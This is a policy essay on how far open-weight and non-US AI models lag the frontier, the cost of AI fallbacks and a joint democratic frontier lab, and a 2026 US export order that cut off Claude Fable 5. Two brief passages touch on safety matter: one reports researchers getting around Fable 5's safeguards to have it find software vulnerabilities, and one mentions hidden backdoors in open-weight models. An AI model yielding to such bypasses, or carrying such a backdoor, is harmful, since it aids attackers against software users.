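The ECI rests on a statistical method from educational testing. It describes each benchmark by its difficulty, D, and by a slope, s, which captures how sharply scores rise with ability. A model with capability C should then get

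expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 0.2, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%. A program adjusts the values for all models and benchmarks together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, and Epoch AI explains that the scale allows comparisons over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to max out. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

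In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the average gap for 2026 so far at four months and 8 points. These figures look inconsistent with Epoch AI's finding that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points and gains fewer than 5 in four months.

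Most of the discrepancy comes from a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it redrew the benchmark scores at random many times and recalculated the index. An open model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these redraws. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

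Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, almost 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, the strongest closed model that spring. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so on best estimates K2.6 was still behind a six-month-old model at the end of May. But K2.6's score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, so under the 5% rule it can count as level with models released well after Gemini 3 Pro, which shortens the measured lag.

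The frontier also moves in steps, while the 14-point trend is a straight line through them. If a new model jumps past the follower's score, the lag starts on that model's release date, even if the trend line crossed that score weeks earlier. The gap in points doesn't account for the 5% rule or the timing of the steps, so the six-month figure is the better measure if "caught up" is meant literally.

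Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. Each lag is the time between the first closed model passing a threshold, such as 45% or 50%, and the first open model passing the same one. Labs can tune their models to public questions or let the questions slip into the training data, and open-model developers seem to do so more.

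Private tests have problems of their own. Testers often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower an open model's score. A few private benchmarks have also been partly exposed to closed labs, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, these problems probably don't explain the entire difference of about four months.

Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggest the same about Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, against 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a non-public test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. PortBench may be harder, so tuning can't be assumed to explain the whole difference. But Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability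 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### The newest figures

How far Kimi K3 trails the US frontier depends heavily on the test. Moonshot announced the model on July 16, 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot selected, it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) put its lag at only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. That index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems.

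scaling01 also used early results from Epoch AI and Moonshot to calculate an unofficial ECI of 155.5 for K3, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. A smooth trend line gives 6.1 months. The newsletter Interconnects judged that the gap, previously put at a disputed 6 to 9 months, had shrunk to perhaps 3 to 5.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures, from December 3. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the scale constant over time, and counted the days since a public closed model first reached each open model's score. K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on November 4, when its score was level with Claude Fable 5.1's. A model that doesn't change falls one day further behind every day, so its lag is smallest at release. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was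 93 days behind.

The lag is longer on cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a result from a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

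| Date (2026) | Model | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's set of tests | About 8 months | CAISI |
| May | Best open-weight models | ECI, average since January | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule | Epoch AI |
| July | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's set of tests | About 6 months | CAISI |
| July | Kimi K3 | Unofficial ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| September | Best open-weight models | IKEA furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
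| October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity ECI | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 64 days | Raschka |
| December | Amazon Ergo | Progress Index | 175 days | Raschka |

Chinese labs made every model named in the table except Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model. Amazon has plenty of computing power, yet Ergo came out nearly six months behind the frontier, so a lag among open models isn't always due to a lack of compute.

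### Mistral's lag

The Chinese results are little help in estimating how far behind a European lab is. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* gives that model, which was released in May 2025, an ECI of 133. OpenAI's first reasoning models had passed that level almost eight months earlier. In December 2025, Vals AI (2025), a company that tests models on professional tasks, ranked Mistral Large 3 in 20th place out of 24 models. The model often failed because it garbled the names of the software tools it needed. Its overall result was similar to that of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with an ECI of about 141. The frontier had passed 141 a year earlier, so Mistral was probably about a year behind, though this estimate is rough because it combines two different indexes.

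Mistral has improved since then. Vals AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) reports that the model solved 65% of a set of programming problems, compared with 35% for Large 3. In May it ranked 32nd of 46 models overall and 10th of the 18 with open weights, so Mistral was well behind the best Chinese and American labs. These tests predate the technological leap that Mensch claimed in October, so they can't show whether it happened.

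A lack of compute explains only part of Mistral's lag. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral used about six times as many operations to train Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, as DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, released five months later. Yet V3 scored nearly 4 points higher on the ECI. Some of that gap reflects five months of progress in the field, but V3 also shows that Mistral could have got more from the compute it had. More money alone would not necessarily bring Mistral as close to the frontier as the Chinese labs are.

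### Why the same capability keeps getting cheaper

Labs behind the frontier benefit from waiting because the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. The cost of training the newest frontier model, however, is rising.

Much of the reduction in compute comes from getting the same ability out of a smaller model. Running a model takes roughly 2 × N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters, so halving N halves the computation. A lab can make a smaller model more capable by distilling a larger one into it or by training it on more data than the Chinchilla results recommend. Epoch AI reports that recent open models have used about 20 times the recommended amount of data per parameter.

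The effect follows from the 6 × N × D rule for training. If a lab keeps its training compute fixed but uses 20 times as much data per parameter, the number of parameters, N, falls by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, and the amount of data, D, rises by the same factor. The smaller model then takes about 4.5 times less compute to run. At about Chinchilla's scale, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts almost the same error for it as for the original model.

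Designs that activate only part of the model for each token save more, as do faster chips and better software for running models on them. Competition can also force companies to accept thinner margins. These savings multiply, so a model three times smaller, on chips twice as cost-effective, with software twice as fast, would cost one-twelfth as much to run.

At a 13-fold annual decline, the cost of a fixed capability falls by more than half in four months and by nearly three quarters in six. A follower can therefore reproduce a frontier model from a few months earlier and serve it for much less than it cost to serve at launch. The follower's reinforcement learning gets cheaper too, because most of it is running the model on practice problems. But the leaders can use the same techniques, and they may have released a small model at a similar price by the time the follower releases its own.

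### What could end following

If a leader kept its best models to itself, followers would have no outputs to train on and less idea of what was possible. Anthropic partly did this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders of critical software because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. About five months later, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similarly strong cyber abilities, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

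This is evidence that limited release doesn't stop followers for long, but it isn't a clean test, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, and scaling01 estimates that it was about as capable overall as Mythos Preview. Z.ai could have learned from Fable 5, or it could have caught up without using Anthropic's models at all. Withholding a model also deprives a leader of revenue it may need to pay for the next one. Published lags are too short when a leader withholds a model, because they count from its public release. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by late February, six weeks before the announcement.

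Leaders could instead sell their models but make distillation harder, by closing suspicious accounts, hiding the models' reasoning or checking customers' identities. These measures might raise a follower's costs, but stopping distillation completely would be difficult. Split across 1,000 accounts, the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used for the Qwen models come to 4 million per account, which is not much for a busy software team. A lab that lost access to the leaders' models could also train on another follower's open-weight model. A European lab could use Kimi or GLM, for example, though it would probably lag further behind the leaders because those models are already behind.

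The larger threat is that the leaders can use their AI to speed up their own research. A frontier lab can use its strongest model before anyone else, and it has the chips to run many copies. Under Greenblatt's formula, in which research labor has an exponent of 0.55, a tenfold increase in effective labor would make software progress about 3.5 times faster. If a follower with slightly older models got a fivefold increase, its progress would be about 2.4 times faster. The leader would then gain an advantage of nearly 50% over the follower, on top of the one it already gets from compute.

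At the current rate of progress, a four-month lag is a gap of almost 5 ECI points. If progress became 3.5 times faster, the same lag would be a gap of more than 16 points, about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3.

There is little sign yet that this has happened. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that the most striking published evidence was OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent, which had been doubling every month. Denain took this as a sign that they found the agent valuable, but not as strong evidence that progress would start feeding on itself within six months. The leaders haven't pulled away from one another either. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Anthropic and OpenAI as tied for first place on the ECI, with Google closer to the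 frontier than at any time since February. Two weeks later, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its lag was the shortest in Raschka's comparison since at least the start of 2025.

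## What a model some months behind the frontier is worth

Being six months behind the frontier matters much more for some uses than for others. If a model reads scanned forms accurately, a tax office loses little by not having a better one. A bank's security team has to find the holes in its software before attackers do, so it needs a stronger model whenever attackers get one.

### Good enough, or better than a rival's

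When a job needs only a fixed level of capability, a lagging model only delays the benefit. Suppose automatic form-reading would save a tax office $10 million a year, and frontier models become reliable enough in January. If the office relies on a model six months behind, it starts in July, a one-time loss of $5 million in savings. After that, it saves as much as an office with the newest model. In a contest with a rival, however, the side with the weaker model stays at a disadvantage for as long as the lag lasts, even if its own model keeps improving.

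Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models near the frontier are enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, including manufacturing, health care and shipping. The exceptions are some military systems, which may have to react milliseconds faster than the enemy's. The claim about most uses rests on judgment rather than a count, but it's plausible for most office work and public services.

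In *Import Imperatives*, the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht expects AI to turn many more activities into contests where small advantages matter, as they do for trading firms that spend heavily to gain microseconds. Governments could struggle too if companies and citizens use AI to produce regulatory filings and legal challenges faster than officials can process them. The prediction is harder to believe for supermarkets, because a competitor can't get a chain's sites and customers by buying a better model.

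Cybersecurity offers the clearest evidence that a few months can matter. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a test that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Kimi K3 in July.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running the attacker's own code through flaws in a browser engine (41 tasks) | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
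| Complete attacks on that network, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

K3 was roughly five months behind the leading models on general capability, but it never achieved the hardest outcome in the tests, which the leaders achieved about half the time. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less out of those models than the testers did.

The gap on the simulated network is roughly in line with the pace of progress. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that the number of attack steps the best public models could complete rose nearly sixfold in 18 months. If that growth were steady, a model five months behind the leader would complete about 60% as many steps, which is about the share K3 completed. The match may be partly coincidence, since the two results come from separate studies.

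Even in cybersecurity, a lot of the work doesn't need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski give the examples of sorting through system logs, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code. The AI-run attacks researchers have seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A hospital with ten-year-old software would gain more from updating it than from a stronger model.

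How much the lag matters also depends on the attacker. A defender using open-weight models isn't at a disadvantage against a criminal gang that uses them too, since both have the same lag. But it is behind a foreign intelligence service with access to frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", which seems about right.

### The case for importing

A country doesn't need its own lab for either kind of use. It can buy access to frontier models for the contests and download open-weight models for the rest. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) advise governments to secure access to the best models, spread their use widely, and keep enough computing power at home for critical services such as health care and national security. They expect countries to fall behind mainly by failing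 to use AI that is already available.

The Wired-Gov article likewise recommends that countries such as the UK and Canada concentrate on deployment, for example by automating farm work or making shipbuilding more productive. But supporters of this advice disagree about how much a country needs the best models. If models near the frontier are good enough for nearly everything, a country can import them from almost anyone and has little to fear from losing access to the best ones. Leicht and the Tony Blair Institute think the best models matter a great deal, in which case the terms of access are much more important.

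Leicht doesn't consider an ordinary subscription or standard API contract secure enough for a country, because the developer can raise prices or retire the model and the customer has little say. Leicht wants governments to negotiate long-term agreements with several developers, covering both public services and private companies, and to pay for software that lets an organization switch models without rebuilding everything around them.

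The economic case for importing is strong because frontier labs spread their development costs over customers worldwide, while a national lab would have to recover its costs from far fewer. But an agreement with an American company doesn't bind the American government, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

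Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including Anthropic's own employees, from both models unless the company obtained a license.

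Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans and customers who used them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
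| June 12 | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenges the order in court |
| June 26 | The government lets trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
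| July 1 | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly |

The June 26 decision covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The last date comes from Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The order may not have prevented anyone from getting a dangerous ability. Anthropic found in its tests that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

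The interruption forced some businesses to stop in the middle of tasks, and Legion told the court that losing access was threatening its survival. But customers could switch to other American models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order did not affect any of the company's other models, so Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *The Once and Future Fable 5* recorded that Anthropic also launched a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, while Fable 5 was unavailable.

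The best alternative from outside the United States was probably Chinese. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. CAISI later estimated that the model was about six months behind the frontier. A French bank that lost Fable 5 would sensibly have tried Opus 4.8 first, then perhaps GPT-5.5, and a European model only after other options. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a domestic model behind the frontier would have helped.

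The order is much better evidence that a foreign government can withdraw a model within hours. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) interpreted it as the long-feared "kill switch" and as a deliberate measure against users outside the United States. The council also pointed out that running American services in French data centers wouldn't prevent a cut-off. Such an order binds the company that supplies the model, wherever its servers are.

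In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis argued that Washington had not targeted Europe. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users, including Americans. Export control was the strongest legal tool they could use immediately, and it happens to restrict access by nationality.

This explanation fits Fable 5 well but Mythos 5 less well. Americans and foreigners lost access to both models at the same time, but a group of American organizations got Mythos 5 back on June 26. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for international partners. Whatever officials intended at the start, allied defenders waited longer than American ones.

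A repeat is possible, though its likelihood is hard to estimate. The Harvard Law Review said it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner prompts its model and gets a reply. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the government's authority plausible. After the controls ended, Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored but US AI policy is still* (2026) described what remained as a licensing system in practice, with officials apparently inventing the rules as they went. In a milder example of the same risk, most users had to wait 13 days for GPT-5.6. OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026).

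### The follower dilemma

The weekend after the order, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argued that a fast follower is the wrong response to this danger. The essay is mostly about what it would take for a group of countries to build a true frontier lab, and Leicht wanted to close off the cheaper compromise. The argument runs as follows:

1. Either the United States tightly restricts access to frontier models, or it doesn't.
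2. If it does, and those models are decisive for the economy and defense, a weaker model is little help.
3. A follower would also fall further behind, because it could no longer train on the leaders' outputs or see what their models can do.
4. If access stays open, a country can import better models without paying to develop its own.

Leicht concludes that a country has no strategic reason to build a follower in either case.

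If this is right, nobody needs to estimate how likely a cut-off is, because an option that is useless in every possible future is useless whatever the odds. But the argument fails if a follower is worth its cost in even one realistic future, so each premise needs strong support.

A weaker model is little help in a contest against a stronger one, but it can still do other work. If a country lost access to American models, its officials could use a model from the previous year to process benefit claims. Leicht accepts that a model behind the frontier is useful for tasks that don't require a frontier model. The obvious objection to paying for a lab to build one is that a government can download such a model instead.

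The claim about copying is stronger, since a follower would lose its best source of training data. But Chinese labs may still have another route to a model that Europe can no longer use, and a European lab could learn from what those labs publish. A follower would probably fall further behind during a cut-off, but Z.ai's progress after the limited release of Mythos Preview suggests that the follower would keep improving.

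Importing is clearly cheaper today. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, questions whether today's costs should decide the choice. The essay notes that the World Bank advised South Korea against making steel in 1969 because the country had no iron ore and Japan made steel more efficiently. By 1981, the Bank was calling the Korean company POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer.

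The comparison shows that a country can acquire an advantage it didn't start with. It is weaker evidence about AI, where the leaders' compute budgets have grown several-fold a year. POSCO is also a single case, which the essay's author picked because it succeeded. The author proposes that national labs build open-weight models as a fallback, with American models remaining the first choice, rather than compete at the frontier.

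### Between open access and a cut-off

The premise that access is either tightly restricted or open leaves out most of what could go wrong. Leicht's own *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three risks for importers: suppliers can raise prices, ration access when computing power is scarce, or cut a customer off altogether. *Against Comparative Advantage* adds that companies already give users different speeds and limits on how much text a model will process. Governments could use the same controls to reward some allies and pressure others. The essay cites a report that Bessent told Japan's government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos.

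A fallback is more useful against such partial restrictions than against a permanent cut-off. If a supplier halves a ministry's allowance, the ministry can move its routine work to a weaker model and save the strong one for cyber defense. The fallback also has little time to become outdated during a short interruption. A model that starts six months behind would be less than seven months behind after a three-week cut-off, but three and a half years behind after three years without improvements.

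A domestic model might also get a country better terms. Suppose a ministry values an American model at $100 million a year. With no alternative, it could end up paying nearly that much. If it could use a free domestic model that it valued at $70 million a year, it would do better by switching if the American company charged more than $30 million.

But the ministry doesn't need a domestic model for this. American companies already compete with one another on price, and anyone can download Kimi or GLM. A domestic model improves the ministry's bargaining position only if it's better than those alternatives or if the ministry refuses to use them. Competition among American companies doesn't protect the ministry from the American government, though, so non-American models matter more in a political dispute. Leicht grants that open-weight followers weaken American developers' leverage "a bit".

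The case for a domestic model is stronger when the data are secret. An intelligence agency may want to train a model on files it can't show to any outside company, which it can do only with weights it holds itself. Foreign open weights would work technically, but *Against Comparative Advantage* warns that a developer could hide a backdoor in a model (harmful behavior that appears only in certain circumstances), and researchers can't yet reliably rule this out. American open-weight models avoid the worry about China, though they trail American companies' best closed models. An agency might therefore accept a weaker domestic model because it knows who trained it and how.

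These replies weaken the dilemma considerably, but most support having a fallback rather than a lab. Leicht comes close to the same position in *Import Imperatives*, which suggests that allies keep a follower lab among them in case they lose access to American models, with Mistral as a possible joint fallback for Europe.

### What a fallback costs and saves

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries starting with little AI capability can't realistically train frontier models, but can afford several other kinds of control. Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or a priority field would cost less than $10 million. Testing models and training people to operate them would cost tens of millions a year. Legal control over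 data costs comparatively little because it mostly requires writing laws and running institutions.

They advise organizations to have at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries, and an open-weight fallback. The organization should store the weights itself and practice switching to them. A government could close a hosting service as easily as it closed access to Fable 5, and in July there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Stored weights are also useless without enough hardware. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of 64 or more AI chips.

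Whether such a fallback is worth buying depends on a simple insurance calculation:

expected yearly saving = yearly chance of a cut-off × its length × loss avoided per month

There are no good estimates of the chance of a cut-off or the losses it would cause, so these numbers are assumptions. Suppose a country would lose $500 million a month without American frontier models, and a fallback built on stored open weights would reduce that to $200 million, saving $300 million a month. The fallback's computers cost $200 million and last four years, which is $50 million a year. Running and testing everything costs another $50 million a year, for a total of $100 million a year.

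| Cut-off | Yearly chance | Expected loss without fallback | Expected loss with fallback | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 50% | $150m | $60m | −$10m |
| 6 months | 3% | $90m | $36m | −$46m |
| 6 months | 10% | $300m | $120m | +$80m |

On these assumptions, the fallback wouldn't quite pay for itself even if an 18-day cut-off of all American models happened every other year. The June order affected only two models, so a fallback would have saved much less. For six-month cut-offs, the fallback breaks even if the chance of one each year is 5.6%. If the same computers did everyday work worth half their yearly cost, that figure would drop to 2.8%.

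The calculation overstates the fallback's value in one respect. A long cut-off would most likely come during a political crisis, when cyberattacks are also more likely, and a weaker model is least useful against those. On the other hand, a government might reasonably pay more than the expected saving to avoid a disaster, as people do when they insure their homes.

A domestic lab is a much more expensive kind of insurance. Suppose it costs taxpayers $1 billion a year after revenue. In a six-month cut-off, it would add little, because the stored weights would still be fairly recent. Over three years, the weights would become badly outdated. If they prevented an average of only $150 million in losses a month, while the lab's newer models prevented $300 million, the lab would save an extra $5.4 billion per cut-off. If the yearly chance of such a cut-off is 10%, that is worth $540 million a year,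 about half of what the lab costs.

Ten such countries sharing one lab would pay $100 million each and gain $540 million each. The lab would break even if the yearly chance of a cut-off were just under 2%, which makes Leicht's joint fallback look like a reasonable purchase. This result assumes that during the cut-off, other developers stop releasing open-weight models or their models become unacceptable. Otherwise, the ten countries could download newer ones for free. If there were only an even chance of that assumption holding, the lab's value would halve.

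The lab also has to be good enough. On the evidence so far, a stored Chinese model would be a stronger fallback than anything Mistral has released, unless the leap Mensch claimed in October proves real.

Leicht wants any support for such a lab to be limited, with no pressure on companies or public bodies to use its models. French officials already have to use a domestic video-calling tool that Leicht says often fails, forcing them to use the phone instead. Forced use of a weaker AI model could cost far more. If it reduced each country's benefit from AI by 5%, or $25 million a month, the loss would be $300 million a year, three times each country's share of the lab's cost.

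## What a new frontier lab outside the United States would require

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that if governments decided that only a frontier lab of their own could protect them from another cut-off, a group of democracies would have to create and fund a new one. Leicht puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years.

### The budget

The essay gives the costs one at a time. They add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

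| Item | Cost | What the money buys | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | $275bn to $300bn | 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, using 5 to 6 gigawatts | Guess, from one American lab's planned build-out |
| Domestic political support | $80bn | Electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and to people who lose out | Guess |
| Staff | $65bn | About 3,150 people and the shares they give up by leaving their old jobs | Guess, partly from reported pay at Meta |
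| Interim compute | $25bn | Rented chips and government supercomputers | Guess, with Anthropic's rent to SpaceX as a guide |
| Existing labs | $25bn | About half of the labs in these countries | Valuations in June 2026 |
| Energy | $13bn | $3bn of electricity, $10bn of grid and power plants | Guess |
| Foreign AI agents | $3bn | 18 months of American coding agents | Guess |

Leicht claims no expertise in chips or data centers and says only that the estimate is the right order of magnitude. Compute deserves the closest check because it makes up more than half of the total. It works out to $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the building, power supply and networking.

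The EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large data centers for AI, look much cheaper. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the European Commission wants seven, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, for a total of €10 billion in public money and €20 billion in private investment. That is about $49,000 per chip, half of Leicht's figure, but the private money is only hoped for, so this is a target. Anthropic's deal for Google's chips is a better comparison because lenders have financed it, at nearly $50 billion for more than a gigawatt, including the data centers. Leicht's figures imply $46 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, which seems about right.

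It is more doubtful that 3 million Blackwell chips would be enough. Each does roughly two and a half times the work of an H100, so together they equal about 7.5 million H100s, more than four times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. But OpenAI's capacity had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach the equivalent of 7.5 million H100s around the end of 2026, while the new lab would get there in 2030. Leicht expects the lab to need less compute than its American rivals because it would have few customers to serve at first. If serving customers takes 40% of a frontier lab's compute, as it did at Anthropic in 2025, having few customers would offset only four or five months of growth at OpenAI's rate.

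Leicht told the interviewer Tom Reed on June 19 that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the project's cost. At that rate, it would now cost close to $600 billion.

Some of the smaller items also look too low. Buying Mistral at its September valuation would take nearly all of the $25 billion for existing labs, and Cohere would cost about as much again. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the $3 billion for electricity would power 5.5 gigawatts of data centers for only about a year. McNeil cites a Commission report that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China.

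The staff budget is generous by comparison. Seven founders would share $2.5 billion. Leicht allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the stated pay of $5 million to $8 million a year each, their total pay over four years would be less than $5 billion. Another $40 billion would pay about 3,000 other employees an average of $3.3 million a year, because the lab couldn't offer them shares that might rise sharply in value.

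The $80 billion for political support, which Leicht calls "a package of bribes", is the easiest item to dispute, because governments might spend some of it on energy subsidies anyway. Without the $80 billion, the total drops to between $406 billion and $431 billion. But the budget covers only the first four years. After that, the lab would have to replace its chips and would probably still need subsidies.

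### Getting governments to pay

Leicht expects governments to pay most of the cost because venture capital in these countries is too small. Governments could afford it, because the project would cost about €110 billion a year and EU public authorities alone buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works annually, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Brookings.

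Agreeing to spend the money is harder. Brookings explains that every member state must approve the EU's long-term budget, that changes to its revenue also need national ratification, and that opponents would probably challenge new joint borrowing in court. Each of these could take longer than the project's schedule allows.

Leicht would start the coalition with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend heavily on American security guarantees. Washington could also try to draw members away one by one by offering data-center investments or exemptions from export controls. To prevent this, Leicht proposes that each member irreversibly commit most of its contribution of money, staff and infrastructure at the start.

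Washington might object to a joint lab. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that coordinates AI supply chains and includes Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that, as Brookings describes it, says members can't also join "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The immediate target seems to be a rival Chinese organization, and Reuters couldn't determine whether the letter would ever be sent, but the wording is broad enough to cover a joint lab.

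The governments would then need a company to run the project. Leicht wants it to resemble an American lab, with a small group of powerful founders and a senior official in each capital to handle relations with the government. It would absorb staff from Mistral and Cohere but wouldn't build on either company, because top researchers think both have failed to reach the frontier. The governments would own shares they could sell later, as with the aircraft maker Airbus.

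Airbus is an encouraging precedent, but Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a much less successful project to create a European cloud and data network. Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. A joint lab could end up like Gaia-X if every government insisted on a site, a share of the jobs and a say in the research. Leicht already expects to spread the lab across several cities, partly for political reasons.

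### Chips and counter-threats

Nvidia is an American company, so Washington could stop the project by refusing to let it export the chips. The administration briefly barred foreigners from using Fable 5, so it would have an obvious reason not to help them build an equivalent. Brookings lists other tools, including license conditions on advanced chips, tighter rules in cloud contracts and trade measures on semiconductors. Leicht told Reed that retaliation could also spread to unrelated tariffs or to intelligence sharing, which matters especially to Europeans because of the war in Ukraine.

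Nvidia would probably want to make the sale. It prefers having many customers to depending on a few giants, and Leicht thinks it has more influence with the current administration than Anthropic does. But that influence might fade, or Nvidia might not have 3 million chips to spare.

Leicht therefore proposes a counter-threat, the "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the chips, the coalition would withhold things that American chip companies need, such as raw materials and the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes those machines. Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for the exports. Leicht also hopes that American officials would expect the project to fail and would rather tolerate it than risk their own supply chain.

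The threat is much weaker without South Korea, which leads in the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. Every one of these chips needs its own memory, so a memory embargo could cut production quickly. A ban on new EUV machines from ASML would act more slowly, because the machines already in factories would keep working. Unless the ban also covered maintenance and spare parts, it would mainly limit how much production could grow later. The coalition that Leicht thinks is most likely doesn't include South Korea, so it could threaten only the slower ban on EUV machines.

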